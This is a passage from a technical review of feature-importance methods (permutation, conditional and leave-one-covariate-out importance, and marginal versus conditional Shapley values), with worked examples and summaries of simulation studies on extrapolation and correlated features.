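The derivation assumes that the sampler draws from the true distribution $p(x_j \mid x_G)$. Mukherjee and colleagues prove in a lemma that if it draws from an approximation $g(x_j \mid x_G)$ instead, the total divergence from the observed distribution is the shift plus a second divergence, which measures how far the approximation is from the true conditional distribution. Enlarging the set reduces the shift but can increase the second divergence, because a distribution conditioned on more variables is harder to estimate.

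Shuffling a feature within groups requires wide groups when there are many conditioning variables, because each group needs enough rows to shuffle. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) warns that the procedure may then again require substantial extrapolation. Another common sampler predicts the feature of interest from the others and shuffles the prediction errors between rows. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, apply it to two uniform features with a correlation of 0.95. Most of the new points land close to the real ones, but some fall outside the range of values that the features can take, even with the full conditioning set, for which the shift should be zero.

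Mukherjee and colleagues also show how to estimate the total divergence. They train a classifier to distinguish observed rows from rows drawn from the other distribution, using equal numbers of both. If the classifier gives a row a probability of 0.8 of being observed, the row is about four times as likely under the observed distribution as under the other one. They combine these ratios into an estimate of the divergence. In their simulations, the estimates stayed accurate with as many as 100 dimensions, while a standard nearest-neighbour method failed beyond five. An analyst could use the same approach to check a planned conditioning set before computing any scores. The estimate would include the sampler's error, which is useful here because the model has to make predictions for the rows the sampler actually produces.

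### A smaller shift with a larger score

A larger set never raises the score in the additive models above, but it can in models with interactions. Let $X_2$ be 0 or 1 with equal probability. When $X_2 = 0$, $X_1$ is always 0. When $X_2 = 1$, $X_1$ is $\sqrt{2}$ or $-\sqrt{2}$ with equal probability. The model $f(x) = x_1x_2$ equals the mean of the target given the features, so it is loss-optimal under squared loss, and the score of $X_1$ is the average squared change in the prediction.

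Rows with $X_2 = 0$ contribute nothing, because the prediction there is zero whatever $X_1$ is. Rows with $X_2 = 1$ have three possible outcomes.

| Redrawn value of $X_1$ | Squared change in prediction | Probability, empty set | Probability, set {$X_2$} |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| same as the original | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| opposite sign | 8 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The average squared change in these rows is 3 with the empty set and 4 with $X_2$ in the set. These rows make up half of the data, so PFI is 1.5 and CFI is 2.0. The free redraw often replaces an extreme value with 0, which moves the prediction only moderately. The conditional redraw never produces a 0 here, so it reverses the sign of the prediction more often. Adding $X_2$ to the set therefore raises the importance score, but it reduces the shift from 0.69 nats to zero.

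A higher score under a larger conditioning set therefore does not indicate a faulty sampler. An analyst also cannot tell from the size of a score how much the model extrapolated.

### Rare and impossible inputs

*Variable importance without impossible data* (Mase, Owen and Seiler, 2022) distinguishes three kinds of unrealistic input. Some are unlikely, such as a defendant with both the lowest age and the most prior arrests in the data. Others are physically impossible. A third kind is logically impossible, such as a person who finished high school before being born or a patient whose lowest oxygen reading is above the average of that patient's readings.

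Redrawing can create impossible inputs but, as in the proof of Lemma 2, it cannot make a possible one impossible. For discrete features, this follows from the law of total probability:

$$p(x_j \mid x_G) = \sum_{x_{R\setminus G}} p(x_j \mid x_G, x_{R\setminus G})\,p(x_{R\setminus G} \mid x_G).$$

A possible input makes at least one term of the sum positive, so the total is positive. Redrawing can also produce an impossible input, because other terms can make the total positive.

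König and colleagues write that inputs which are improbable or impossible in the observed distribution can become probable "and vice versa". Probable inputs can become improbable, but they cannot become impossible.

An example by Mase and colleagues shows how hard it can be to exclude impossible inputs. It has three features, each 0 or 1. Seven of the eight combinations are equally common, and the eighth, (1, 1, 0), never occurs. One of their two models, $f(x) = x_1x_2(1-x_3)$, predicts 1 for the impossible combination and 0 for every real row. If the mean of the target is also 0, the model is loss-optimal, and under squared loss the score of $X_1$ equals the share of redrawn rows that are impossible.

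| Conditioning set | Shift (nats) | Share of impossible rows = score of $X_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| empty | 0.09 | 6.1% |
| {$X_2$} or {$X_3$} | 0.07 | 4.8% |
| {$X_2$, $X_3$} | 0 | 0 |

If the inclusion ran the other way, as printed in the proof of Lemma 2, all of these scores would have to be zero. Conditioning on only one of the two other features does little to prevent the unseen input (1, 1, 0), because each pair of its values occurs in the data and only the three together do not. In the example with the close substitute, by contrast, conditioning on a single variable is enough to prevent most unseen inputs.

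The shift also puts a ceiling on the share of impossible inputs. Write $S$ for the set of possible inputs. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so

$$-D(p\,\|\,q_G) = \mathbb{E}_p\left[\log\frac{q_G}{p}\right] \le \log \mathbb{E}_p\left[\frac{q_G}{p}\right] = \log q_G(S).$$

The share of redrawn inputs that are possible is thus at least $e^{-\text{shift}}$. If the five houses were the whole population, a free redraw of floor area would have a shift of 0.67 nats, so at most 49% of the redrawn houses could be impossible. The actual share is 48%. A small shift therefore guarantees few impossible inputs, but the shift can also be large when there are none. In the example with the normal variables, every combination of values is possible, yet the shift for the empty set is 1.24 nats.

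*Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that mistaking one direction of the divergence for the other leads to "qualitatively wrong conclusions". $D(p\,\|\,q_G)$ averages over real inputs and grows when redrawing makes them rarer. $D(q_G\,\|\,p)$ averages over redrawn inputs and grows when they are rare in the data, which is arguably closer to what people mean by extrapolation. For the normal variables and the empty set, $D(q_G\,\|\,p)$ is 9.76 nats. But it is infinite if redrawing can produce even one impossible input, so it cannot distinguish the three binary features, where 6% of rows are impossible, from the five houses, where 48% are.

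In theory, with enough rows and a flexible enough model, training would eventually settle the prediction for a rare input, but no amount of data would settle it for an impossible one. The example with $f(x) = x_1x_2$ illustrates this. The simpler model $f(x) = x_1$ makes the same prediction for every possible input, because $X_1$ is always 0 when $X_2$ is 0. Both models are loss-optimal and have a CFI of 2.0, but the PFI of $X_1$ is 1.5 for $x_1x_2$ and 2.0 for $x_1$. The whole difference comes from rows in which $X_2$ is 0 and the redrawn $X_1$ is not.

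The distinction between impossible and very unlikely inputs matters less with real sample sizes. Hooker and Mentch built their two correlated features by rescaling correlated normal variables, so no point in the unit square is impossible. But a point with 0.9 on one feature and 0.1 on the other is more than a million times as likely after a free shuffle as in the data. They trained random forests on 200 rows at a time, so a forest is about as unlikely to have seen such a point as an impossible one. Mase and colleagues add that no one can reliably determine exactly where the range of possible inputs ends. An analyst can use definitions to rule out a systolic blood pressure below the diastolic one, but no definition sets a maximum floor area for a one-room house.

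## What does a smaller set reveal about how the model works?

König and colleagues accept that a smaller conditioning set makes a model extrapolate, or predict for inputs unlike its training data. But they argue that it also gives more insight into the model's mechanism, which they call "highly desirable" for purposes like safety. The mechanism is how the model's output changes with each input, whether or not the resulting combination of inputs ever occurs in the data. For example, it includes how the model would respond if one of its sensors failed. They give a reason for their claim but no experimental evidence, since both of their simulations concern other questions.

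### A wider range of inputs

When the conditioning set is empty, the redrawn values of the feature of interest cover its whole distribution for every combination of the remaining features, but they stay near the original value when the set contains a close substitute. In the earlier example, where $X_2$ was a rough substitute for $X_1$ and $X_3$ a close one, the redrawn values of $X_1$ have a standard deviation of 1 with the empty set, 0.71 given $X_2$ and 0.30 given $X_3$. Conditioning on $X_3$ therefore tests the model over a range less than a third as wide as with the empty set.

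Nothing the model does outside that range affects the score. Suppose the house-price model had a bug that added a million euros to the price of any one-room house larger than 100 square metres. Neither the five houses nor the restricted shuffle would trigger it, so the test error would stay at 4 and floor area would still score 18. But the free shuffle gives both one-room houses more than 100 square metres, so its score would rise from 196 to 596.

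### Three models that agree on all the data

Two thermometers in the same tank always show the same temperature. Their readings, measured from the average, are $X_1$ and $X_2$, each with variance 1. The target $Y$ is $X_1$ plus independent noise. The models $x_1$, $x_2$ and $10x_1 - 9x_2$ make the same predictions for every row that can occur, and all three are loss-optimal under squared loss. Each model is additive, so a feature's score is twice its squared coefficient times the part of the feature's variance that the conditioning set leaves unexplained.

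| Model | PFI of $X_1$ | PFI of $X_2$ | CFI of either |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| $10x_1 - 9x_2$ | 200 | 162 | 0 |

PFI distinguishes the three mechanisms, but CFI cannot because its conditional redraw reproduces the original column, as with the exact copy earlier. More data or a better sampler would not help, because the models differ only on inputs that CFI never uses.

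The difference matters if, for example, the first thermometer breaks and reports the average temperature from then on. The expected squared loss then rises by 1 for the model $x_1$, by nothing for $x_2$ and by 100 for $10x_1 - 9x_2$. In each case the rise is half the PFI of $X_1$. The CFI of $X_1$ is zero for all three models, so it gives no indication of these increases.

However, every model of the form $ax_1 + (1-a)x_2$ fits the data equally well, so the data gave no reason to prefer any of them. The PFI of $X_1$ is $2a^2$, which can be any number from zero upwards, and the training procedure determines $a$. Ridge regression, which penalises squared coefficients, would split the weight evenly and give each thermometer a PFI of about 0.5. Other procedures mostly use one copy. In *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, Oh (2026) trained gradient-boosted trees on data with a near-copy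 of a feature, and the copy had no relevant effect on the prediction in 72% of the rows examined. A PFI of 200 therefore describes one trained model, not the thermometers or tanks. Likewise, the positive PFI that the model $x_1 - x_2$ gave to a useless feature correctly described the model, even though it misdescribed the data.

Even as a description of the model, PFI is incomplete. The model $2x_2 - x_1$ also agrees with the others on all the data and gives $X_1$ a PFI of 2, the same as the model $x_1$ does, but raising $X_1$ lowers the first model's prediction and raises the second's. The loss can also hide a mechanism that the redrawing exposes. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (Molnar, König and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which gradient-boosted trees use 20 independent features to predict a target unrelated to any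 of them. The model overfitted and used many of the features, but their PFI on test data was about zero, as Lemma 1 implies for pure noise. A measure based on changes in the prediction instead of the loss revealed which features the model used. So a small set widens the range of inputs, but someone interested purely in the mechanism should also look at how far the predictions move.

### True to the model or true to the data

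Researchers have argued about this choice mostly in connection with Shapley values, which divide a single prediction among the features. The idea comes from game theory. A player's Shapley value is the average amount by which the payoff grows when that player joins the game, taken over all the orders in which the players could arrive. For a model, the features are the players and the prediction is the payoff. The analyst therefore needs a value $v(S)$ for the prediction when only the features in a group $S$ are available, and has to average over the others, $\bar S$. There are two common ways to do this:

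$$
\begin{aligned}
v_{\text{marginal}}(S) &= \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big], \\
v_{\text{conditional}}(S) &= \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \mid X_S = x_S\big].
\end{aligned}
$$

Marginal Shapley values are computed by drawing the missing features independently of the available ones, which creates unseen combinations, as in PFI. Conditional Shapley values preserve the relationship between the missing and available features, as CFI does. When both thermometers read $x$, the marginal Shapley values of $X_1$ and $X_2$ are $x$ and 0 for the model $x_1$, 0 and $x$ for $x_2$, and $10x$ and $-9x$ for $10x_1 - 9x_2$. The conditional values are $x/2$ and $x/2$ for all three models.

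*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) defends the marginal version with a causal argument. It distinguishes an object's real properties from the numbers entered into the model. Floor area and number of rooms are related in real houses, but anyone can change one on the input form without changing the other. The inputs cause the output, and no other causal knowledge is needed to work out what happens when someone sets an input to a new value. The remaining inputs keep their ordinary distribution, which gives the marginal formula. Conditioning instead changes that distribution to reflect what the observed value suggests about the other features. In the paper's example, two binary features are always equal, each is 1 half the time, and the model returns $x_1$. When both are 1, the prediction exceeds its average by one half. The conditional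 version credits half of this excess to $X_2$, which the model never uses.

They also compared both versions on linear models, using simulated data and smartphone recordings of human activity. They defined a feature's true contribution as its coefficient times its distance from the mean, and the marginal values came closer to it. But for a linear model, the marginal Shapley value equals this contribution exactly. The experiment therefore measures how well each version recovers the marginal answer and gives no evidence that this answer is the right one.

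Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, make a similar objection using an axiom they call Dummy, under which a feature that the model ignores should receive no credit. They trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but the conditional version also gave credit to the other seven. They worry that in a fairness audit, such credit could lead someone to believe that a model uses a feature it ignores. They prefer to replace missing features with values from a fixed comparison row, which satisfies the axiom but can also create unrealistic inputs.

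This objection doesn't apply to CFI because, by Lemma 2, a feature that the model ignores scores zero for every conditioning set. But CFI can also give zero to a feature that the model uses heavily, as in the model $10x_1 - 9x_2$.

The causal argument carries over, but it supports small sets less than it may seem to. Redrawing a feature overwrites one of the model's inputs whichever set the analyst chooses, and König and colleagues call the redrawn distribution "interventional" for every set. A larger set only restricts which values replace the original. Janzing and colleagues are right that a model's prediction for an unseen input is a well-defined effect of its inputs, but whether that effect is worth measuring depends on what could happen to the inputs.

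### The case for staying on the data

In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) generalize the thermometer example but draw the opposite conclusion. If the features always satisfy some equation, such as $x_1 - x_2 = 0$, a developer can add any multiple of its left-hand side to the model without changing any prediction on real data. For example, adding $9(x_1 - x_2)$ to the model $x_1$ gives $10x_1 - 9x_2$. Frye and colleagues argue that models that make the same predictions on all real data should get the same explanation, even if their formulas differ.

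An experiment with census data shows how marginal Shapley values can mislead an auditor. Researchers trained a neural network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new model made the same prediction as the old one for 98.5% of the data. The marginal Shapley value of sex fell to zero, while the conditional values stayed similar. An auditor who relied on the marginal value would conclude that the model no longer depends on sex, though it treats nearly everyone as before.

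This is a strong point against using a marginal score to clear a model of bias, but it isn't an argument for CFI. If a model reconstructs sex from other features and doesn't use the recorded value, the CFI of sex is zero too. König and colleagues say that neither PFI nor CFI can expose this kind of indirect influence. The conditional Shapley value detects it because it gives credit to features that carry information about the model's inputs, which is what Sundararajan and Najmi object to.

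Frye and colleagues also argue that marginal redrawing is not a good way to study a model's mechanism. They call it uncontrolled because the analyst combines values from different rows at random, then averages the model's outputs in regions where training has not constrained its behaviour. In one of their tests, 20 features are noisy readings of the same hidden value, which is 0 or 1. In 1% of the rows, the first five features instead reflect the opposite value, and a model learns to detect these outliers with perfect accuracy. A correct explanation of an outlier should give those five features the five largest Shapley values. Marginal Shapley values failed to do this in a quarter of cases when there was little noise and in two thirds when there was more, while conditional Shapley values failed far less often.

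The cause of the failures is partly specific to this task. Combining parts of an ordinary row whose hidden value is 0 with parts of one whose hidden value is 1 produces a row with contradictory readings, which an outlier detector should flag. The model's response to many of these inputs was therefore reasonable. But the marginal version measures each feature against a background full of these artificial outliers, so it is a poor way to find out why the row being explained differs from ordinary ones. The artificial rows may still be informative about how the detector works.

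### Different questions

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that neither version is always right. An explanation can be true to the model, describing how this function responds to its inputs, or true to the data, describing which features carry information about the outcome. The paper gives one experiment for each aim.

In the first, a logistic regression predicts whether borrowers will default on a loan. For each applicant, Chen and colleagues ranked the features by Shapley value and set up to ten of them to their average values, one after another. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking, as expected, because marginal values measure the effect of changing one input while leaving the others alone. The test is fair for an applicant who can change single entries on the form. But paying off a debt may change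 several entries at once, and then the relationships among the features matter again.

In the other experiment, they took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 of them plus noise. They fitted a lasso, a linear regression that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Here the conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes, because it shared the credit with correlated genes that the lasso had dropped. Marginal values gave similar results when they instead fitted an elastic net, a related regression that spreads weight over correlated features. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while estimating the quantities needed for the conditional values took six hours.

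Conditional Shapley values share credit among correlated features, but CFI gives none of them credit. If two genes are always equally active and one drives the drug response, each receives half the Shapley credit and both have a CFI of zero. CFI is true to the data only in the narrower sense that it measures what a feature adds to all the others, which is not enough reason for gene researchers to use it.

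Later work has not settled the matter. Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, criticise both versions. They argue that a developer can manipulate even accurately computed conditional values by changing the model where data are sparse. Their alternative gives less weight to the model's output where inputs are rare and none where they are impossible, so it cannot distinguish the three thermometer models either. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard and leaves the marginal one aside. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) takes much the same position as Chen and colleagues, recommending the marginal version for debugging and discovering mechanisms, and the conditional one for predictive importance under the observed distribution.

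That division seems right. Much of the dispute is about whether two models that agree on every real row count as the same model. They do if the question is how the model has treated people so far, but not if the question is what happens when a thermometer breaks.

### When do unseen inputs matter?

Molnar and colleagues write that extrapolation is a problem for studying how a model behaves on realistic data but can be the correct choice for studying its sensitivity outside that data. The second kind of study is only worth doing if the unseen inputs could turn up once the model is in use, which depends on why the features were related.

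- **Equipment:** the two thermometers agree because both work and hang in the same tank. A fault in one of them, or a technician who moves it, breaks the relationship.
- **Rules and habits:** a town may have no large one-room houses because its planning rules forbid them. If the council changes the rules and builders start to offer lofts, House A with 150 square metres becomes a real house, and the model has to price it.
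- **Definitions and physical laws:** no change in policy will produce a patient whose systolic blood pressure is below the diastolic. Such a row can reach the model only as a data error, and if the software rejects it, the model's prediction for it has no consequences.

Some changes in conditions leave a relationship intact. If a heat wave warms the tank beyond anything in the training data, both thermometers rise together, so the three models' predictions still agree despite their differences in PFI.

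The best argument for small conditioning sets in safety work is that models that perform equally well on ordinary data can behave very differently on inputs outside the observed distribution. An ordinary test set comes from that distribution, so no accuracy figure computed from it can distinguish the model $x_1$ from $10x_1 - 9x_2$. A free shuffle can distinguish them with the same data and no further training.

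The argument supports using PFI to detect possible problems more than to rule them out. A high score shows that breaking a feature's relationships can greatly increase the model's error, but the average increase may come mostly from combinations that will never occur. A low score doesn't prove that the model is safe, because a dangerous response in a few shuffled rows hardly changes the average. Redrawing also changes only one feature and leaves the others in combinations that occur in the data, so the test never includes an unseen combination of two other features, whatever the conditioning set.

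An intermediate conditioning set can break only the relationships that might change. For example, redrawing systolic pressure given diastolic pressure takes each replacement from a patient with the same diastolic reading, so the systolic reading never falls below the diastolic one. The redraw still breaks the link between systolic pressure and medication, which a new treatment guideline could change.

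### How much the choice changes individual explanations

Oh measured how much the choice affects explanations of single predictions by replacing one feature in a given row with values from other rows and averaging the change in the prediction. The marginal sampler takes these values from randomly chosen training rows. The conditional sampler takes them from the $k$ rows most similar to the given row on the two features that correlate most with the replaced feature. The conditional sampler therefore approximates a redraw with a conditioning set of only two features, so the results don't show how much a full conditional redraw would differ.

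Oh explained 20 predictions of a random forest on each of six datasets and compared the resulting feature rankings. Kendall's $\tau$ is the share of feature pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so identical rankings have a $\tau$ of 1.

| Dataset | $\tau$ with $k = 20$ | $\tau$ with $k = 200$ | Overlap of the top three features, $k = 20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
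| California house prices | 0.47 | 0.58 | 62% |
| Wine quality | 0.53 | 0.60 | 77% |
| Income (US census) | 0.55 | 0.65 | 65% |
| Bicycle rentals | 0.61 | 0.70 | 52% |
| Diabetes indicators | 0.68 | 0.76 | 70% |
| Medical insurance charges | 0.81 | 0.82 | 93% |

For the California data with $k = 20$, roughly 73% of feature pairs kept their order, compared with 91% for the insurance data. Agreement is generally higher with more neighbours because a larger neighbourhood looks more like the whole dataset. The order changed most for strongly correlated features, such as latitude and longitude in the housing data and the acidity measurements in the wine data. These figures show that the choice matters even with only two conditioning features, but not which ranking is better, because real data have no known correct ranking.

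A simulation with a known answer favours the marginal sampler. Oh generated eight features and the target $x_1 + x_2 + 5x_3x_4$, with a correlation of about 0.8 between $X_1$ and $X_3$, and asked which pair of features interacts. The marginal sampler identified $X_3$ and $X_4$ more accurately. With conditional sampling, the correct pair came first in 79% of cases for random forests and 84% for gradient-boosted trees. (Oh's summary table gives 89% and 91% for marginal sampling, but those are averages over seven simulations, including this one, so they don't measure the gap in this one alone.)

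A likely reason is that conditional sampling weakens the signal. For the term $5x_3x_4$, Oh's interaction score is the average of $5(x_3 - z_3)(x_4 - z_4)$, where $z_3$ and $z_4$ are the replacement values. The conditional sampler keeps $z_3$ close to $x_3$, which shrinks the product and makes it easier for a fitted model's small errors to outweigh it. When Oh applied the conditional sampler to the true function, which has no such errors, the method found the correct pair every time. A stronger signal is the benefit that König and colleagues claim for a wider range of inputs. The simulation was a mild test of the drawback, which is that some of those inputs are unfamiliar to the model. The correlated features $X_1$ and $X_3$ don't interact, so a model that has learned their separate effects can predict sensibly even for combinations of the two that it has rarely seen.

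## How much do unseen inputs distort the scores, and does refitting the model avoid them?

A harder test uses correlated features that each have their own effect, so the model has to extrapolate when shuffling breaks the correlation. Strobl and colleagues ran an early test of this kind when they proposed the restricted shuffle.

### Correlated features in random forests

Strobl and colleagues simulated a target that is a weighted sum of twelve features plus noise. Each feature has variance 1. The first four correlate with each other at 0.9, and the other eight are independent. The last two columns of the table show what each score would be if the model had learned the true function perfectly, calculated with the formula for additive models.

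| Features | Correlated | Coefficient | PFI of the true function | CFI of the true function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$, $X_2$ | yes | 5 | 50 | 6.6 |
| $X_3$ | yes | 2 | 8 | 1.1 |
| $X_4$ | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $X_5$, $X_6$ | no | −5 | 50 | 50 |
| $X_7$ | no | −2 | 8 | 8 |
| $X_8$ to $X_{12}$ | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Strobl and colleagues repeated the simulation 500 times and fitted random forests. Under the free shuffle, the importance scores of all four correlated features were far too high relative to their coefficients, even for $X_4$, which has no effect. The researchers blame both the way trees grow and the free shuffle itself. But the PFI of the true function matches the coefficients exactly, so the free shuffle inflates the scores only when it is applied to a forest instead of the true function.

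Trees grow by splitting the data on one feature at a time, and the first split depends only on how strongly each feature is associated with the target on its own. $X_4$ has a covariance of 10.8 with the target because it is correlated with three influential features, while $X_5$ has a covariance of −5. A tree is more likely to split first on the useless $X_4$ than on $X_5$, and this happened in the simulation whenever several features were available for the split. Later splits corrected only part of the imbalance. The scores were most inflated when only a few randomly selected features were available at each split, because the influential features correlated with $X_4$ were then often missing.

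The restricted shuffle gave $X_1$ and $X_2$ nearly the same importance as $X_5$ and $X_6$. The scores of $X_3$ and $X_4$ fell but stayed above those of $X_7$ and $X_8$. Strobl and colleagues count this as a success because the scores are closer to the coefficients. But exact conditioning would produce different scores, since the CFI of the true function is 6.6 for $X_1$ and 50 for $X_5$. The groups were probably too coarse to hold the other features fixed, so the result supports partial conditioning in a forest more than CFI. It also casts doubt on their remark that conditioning too strictly does no harm in theory.

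Strobl and colleagues' real-data example uses 310 short protein fragments, some of which bind to a target molecule, described by 104 chemical properties. Switching from the free to the restricted shuffle moved the polarity at position three from 11th to 7th place. Two other properties, which correlate with influential ones, swapped 8th and 9th place. Strobl and colleagues conclude that the polarity at position three "is really more important", but nobody knows the true ranking, and the changes are small.

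Whether forests favour correlated features also depends on how they choose their splits. *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* (2010) contrasts these findings with a report by Nicodemus and Malley that forests using the Gini index, a common splitting criterion in classification, favour uncorrelated features across all splits unless the effects are large.

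### One dataset, three kinds of model

Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, an expanded version of Hooker and Mentch's paper, compared forests with other models. They simulated ten features, each uniform between 0 and 1, and a target equal to

$$x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5 + 0x_6 + 0.5x_7 + 0.8x_8 + 1.2x_9 + 1.5x_{10}$$

plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. All features are independent except $X_1$ and $X_2$, whose correlation they varied. They trained a random forest, a neural network with 20 hidden units and a linear regression on 2,000 rows, and averaged the PFI ranks over 50 simulations.

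With independent features, all three models ranked the features by their coefficients. At a correlation of 0.9, the linear regression still did, but the forest and the neural network ranked $X_1$ and $X_2$ above $X_3$, $X_4$ and $X_5$, which have the same coefficient, and often above $X_9$. Ranking above the tied features could reflect only a small difference in scores. Ranking above $X_9$ requires a sizeable error, because PFI grows with the square of the coefficient and $X_9$ should score 44% more than $X_1$.

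They then lowered the coefficients of $X_1$ and $X_2$ to 0.8 and used between 100 and 5,000 rows. More data removed the inflation at low correlations but only reduced it at high ones, where the average rank never fell below 5. The correct average is 4, because three features now tie for third to fifth place from the bottom. (The paper's text gives 5 as the correct value, but a figure caption gives 4.)

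Distorted scores can also lead to poor feature selection, because some analysts select features by repeatedly deleting the one with the lowest score. Hooker and colleagues point out that this could keep two correlated features, even though each adds little to the other, and delete features that predict more.

### Why the models disagree away from the data

To find the cause, Hooker and colleagues simplified the problem to two features with a correlation of 0.9 and a target equal to $X_1$ plus noise, so $X_2$ has no effect. If a row has both features at 0.1 and $X_2$ is redrawn as 0.9, the right prediction is still 0.1, but there are almost no training rows near the new point.

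A tree divides the inputs into rectangles and predicts the average target of the training rows in each one. Every rectangle contains training rows, so the one that covers the new point must extend to where there is data. In some trees it includes rows where both features are near 0.1, and the prediction is about right. In others it includes rows where both are near 0.9, and the prediction is about 0.9. If a quarter of the trees predict 0.9, the forest predicts 0.3, and the useless $X_2$ gets a positive score. Near the real data, the forest's predictions depend almost entirely on $X_1$, as they should.

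This explains why a useless feature gains importance, but not why both features gain when both have an effect. Hooker and colleagues add that forests split more often on correlated features, as in Strobl and colleagues' simulation. In the ten-feature data, the target rises by about 1.9 for each unit of $X_1$, compared with 1.5 for $X_{10}$, because $X_2$ rises with $X_1$. Hooker and Mentch mention that the extra splits also reduce the forest's usual bias near the edges of a feature's range.

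Neural networks have a different problem because they extrapolate inconsistently. When Hooker and colleagues trained 100 networks on samples from the same two-feature distribution, the predictions agreed near the data and diverged away from it. These fluctuations increase the squared error whether they go up or down, so PFI rises.

A linear regression extends the same slope everywhere, and in this simulation that slope is correct everywhere because the true function is linear and 2,000 rows are enough to estimate each coefficient to within a few hundredths. But a linear regression fitted to a curved relationship would extrapolate badly, and even one of the right form can have unreliable coefficients if two features are similar enough. Hooker and colleagues therefore understate the risk with linear models when they contend that the free shuffle misleads only when features are correlated and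 the model is flexible.

These scores are correct for someone who wants to know what a particular forest does, because the forest does respond to $X_2$ in the empty corners. Hooker and colleagues, however, treat the forest's score as an estimate of the true function's score, and say explicitly that they are not auditing a fixed model. Their experiments show that this estimate is biased upwards for correlated features.

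### The five-feature simulation

The five-feature simulation by Ewald and colleagues shows this problem in a linear model. The target depends only on $X_4$ and $X_5$. $X_1$ and $X_2$ are the near-copies unrelated to the target, and $X_3$ is a close substitute for $X_4$. On 3,000 test rows, the linear regression with interactions had a mean squared error of 0.0103, very close to the unavoidable 0.01 from noise. A random forest trained on the same data had an error of 0.0189.

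The table gives the scores that the squared-loss formulas imply for the loss-optimal model, including refitting importance (LOCO).

| Feature | PFI | CFI | LOCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$, $X_2$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $X_3$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $X_4$ | 4.04 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| $X_5$ | 4.02 | 4.02 | 2.01 |

The trained forest followed this pattern, with PFI picking out $X_4$ and $X_5$ while CFI and LOCO picked out only $X_5$. The linear regression had a lower test error and gave the same results for CFI and LOCO, but its PFI was more misleading because the term $0.36x_1 - 0.36x_2$ adds about 0.26 to the PFI of both near-copies, $X_1$ and $X_2$.

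A useless near-copy therefore gets about 6% of the highest PFI, while $X_4$, from which the target is computed, gets 1% of the highest CFI. That 1% isn't negligible in absolute terms, because without $X_4$ a model has to use $X_3$ instead, and its lowest achievable error triples from 0.01 to 0.03.

### Training again without the feature

Hooker and colleagues recommend four alternatives to the free shuffle. Each requires at least one additional model, either of the target or of the feature of interest.

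| Alternative | What happens to the feature | Train the model again? | Rows used for scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional importance (CFI) | redrawn given all other features | no | redrawn |
| LOCO | removed | yes | real |
| Permute and relearn | shuffled freely before training | yes | real |
| Condition and relearn | redrawn given all other features before training | yes | real |

Both relearning methods keep the altered column only so that the number of features stays the same. The column adds no information about the target beyond what the other features provide, so in large samples a well-trained model predicts as if the feature were absent, as in LOCO. None of the three retraining methods evaluates a model on feature combinations unlike those it was trained on.

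LOCO and CFI both measure the loss that the other features cannot make up for, CFI because its redrawn values keep only the information in those features. For optimal models under squared loss, the two scores differ only by the factor of two derived earlier, so they rank the features identically. Hooker and colleagues state two theorems that disagree on this factor. In one, all four scores are equal, and in the other, LOCO is half of the rest. By the earlier derivation, CFI is twice each of the other three. In their ten-feature simulation, all four scores ranked the features the same way, apart from random variation, for forests, neural networks and linear models.

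That ranking is very different from the order of the coefficients. The scores for the true function at a correlation of 0.9 are as follows.

| Feature removed or redrawn | Coefficient | PFI | LOCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_{10}$ | 1.5 | 0.375 | 0.188 |
| $X_9$ | 1.2 | 0.240 | 0.120 |
| $X_3$, $X_4$ or $X_5$ | 1 | 0.167 | 0.083 |
| $X_8$ | 0.8 | 0.107 | 0.053 |
| $X_7$ | 0.5 | 0.042 | 0.021 |
| $X_1$ or $X_2$ | 1 | 0.167 | 0.017 |
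| $X_6$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

LOCO ranks $X_1$ and $X_2$ below $X_7$, although its coefficient is half theirs. Hooker and colleagues call this the compensation effect, because each feature compensates for the loss of the other. The effect becomes extreme when two columns are almost identical. Removing either one and refitting then barely increases the model's error, even if the target depends only on those two.

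Hooker and colleagues find that the most reliable remedy is to remove correlated features together and retrain the model. Removing $X_1$ and $X_2$ as a pair raises the loss by 0.315, more than removing any single feature does, although their separate LOCO scores add up to only 0.034. This joint effect can't be worked out from single-feature scores, so the analyst has to know which features to group.

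Hooker and colleagues also compared rankings for hourly bicycle rentals, using a forest with 14 features. Temperature looked important under the free shuffle but quite unimportant when they shuffled it and trained again. They warn that selecting features by the free-shuffle ranking could keep temperature and discard the year. However, the public dataset also has a column for how warm it feels, which nearly duplicates temperature. If the model used both, temperature's low score after retraining may mean only that one of them is enough, not that the weather hardly affects cycling.

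### What LOCO no longer describes

LOCO avoids unseen inputs by comparing the original model with a refitted one, so its score is not a property of the original model. With the two identical thermometers, a model retrained without the first uses the second instead. Both thermometers therefore have a LOCO of zero, whether the original model was $x_1$ or $10x_1 - 9x_2$, and LOCO does not reveal the latter model's extreme sensitivity to a thermometer fault. An auditor who cannot retrain a proprietary model cannot compute LOCO.

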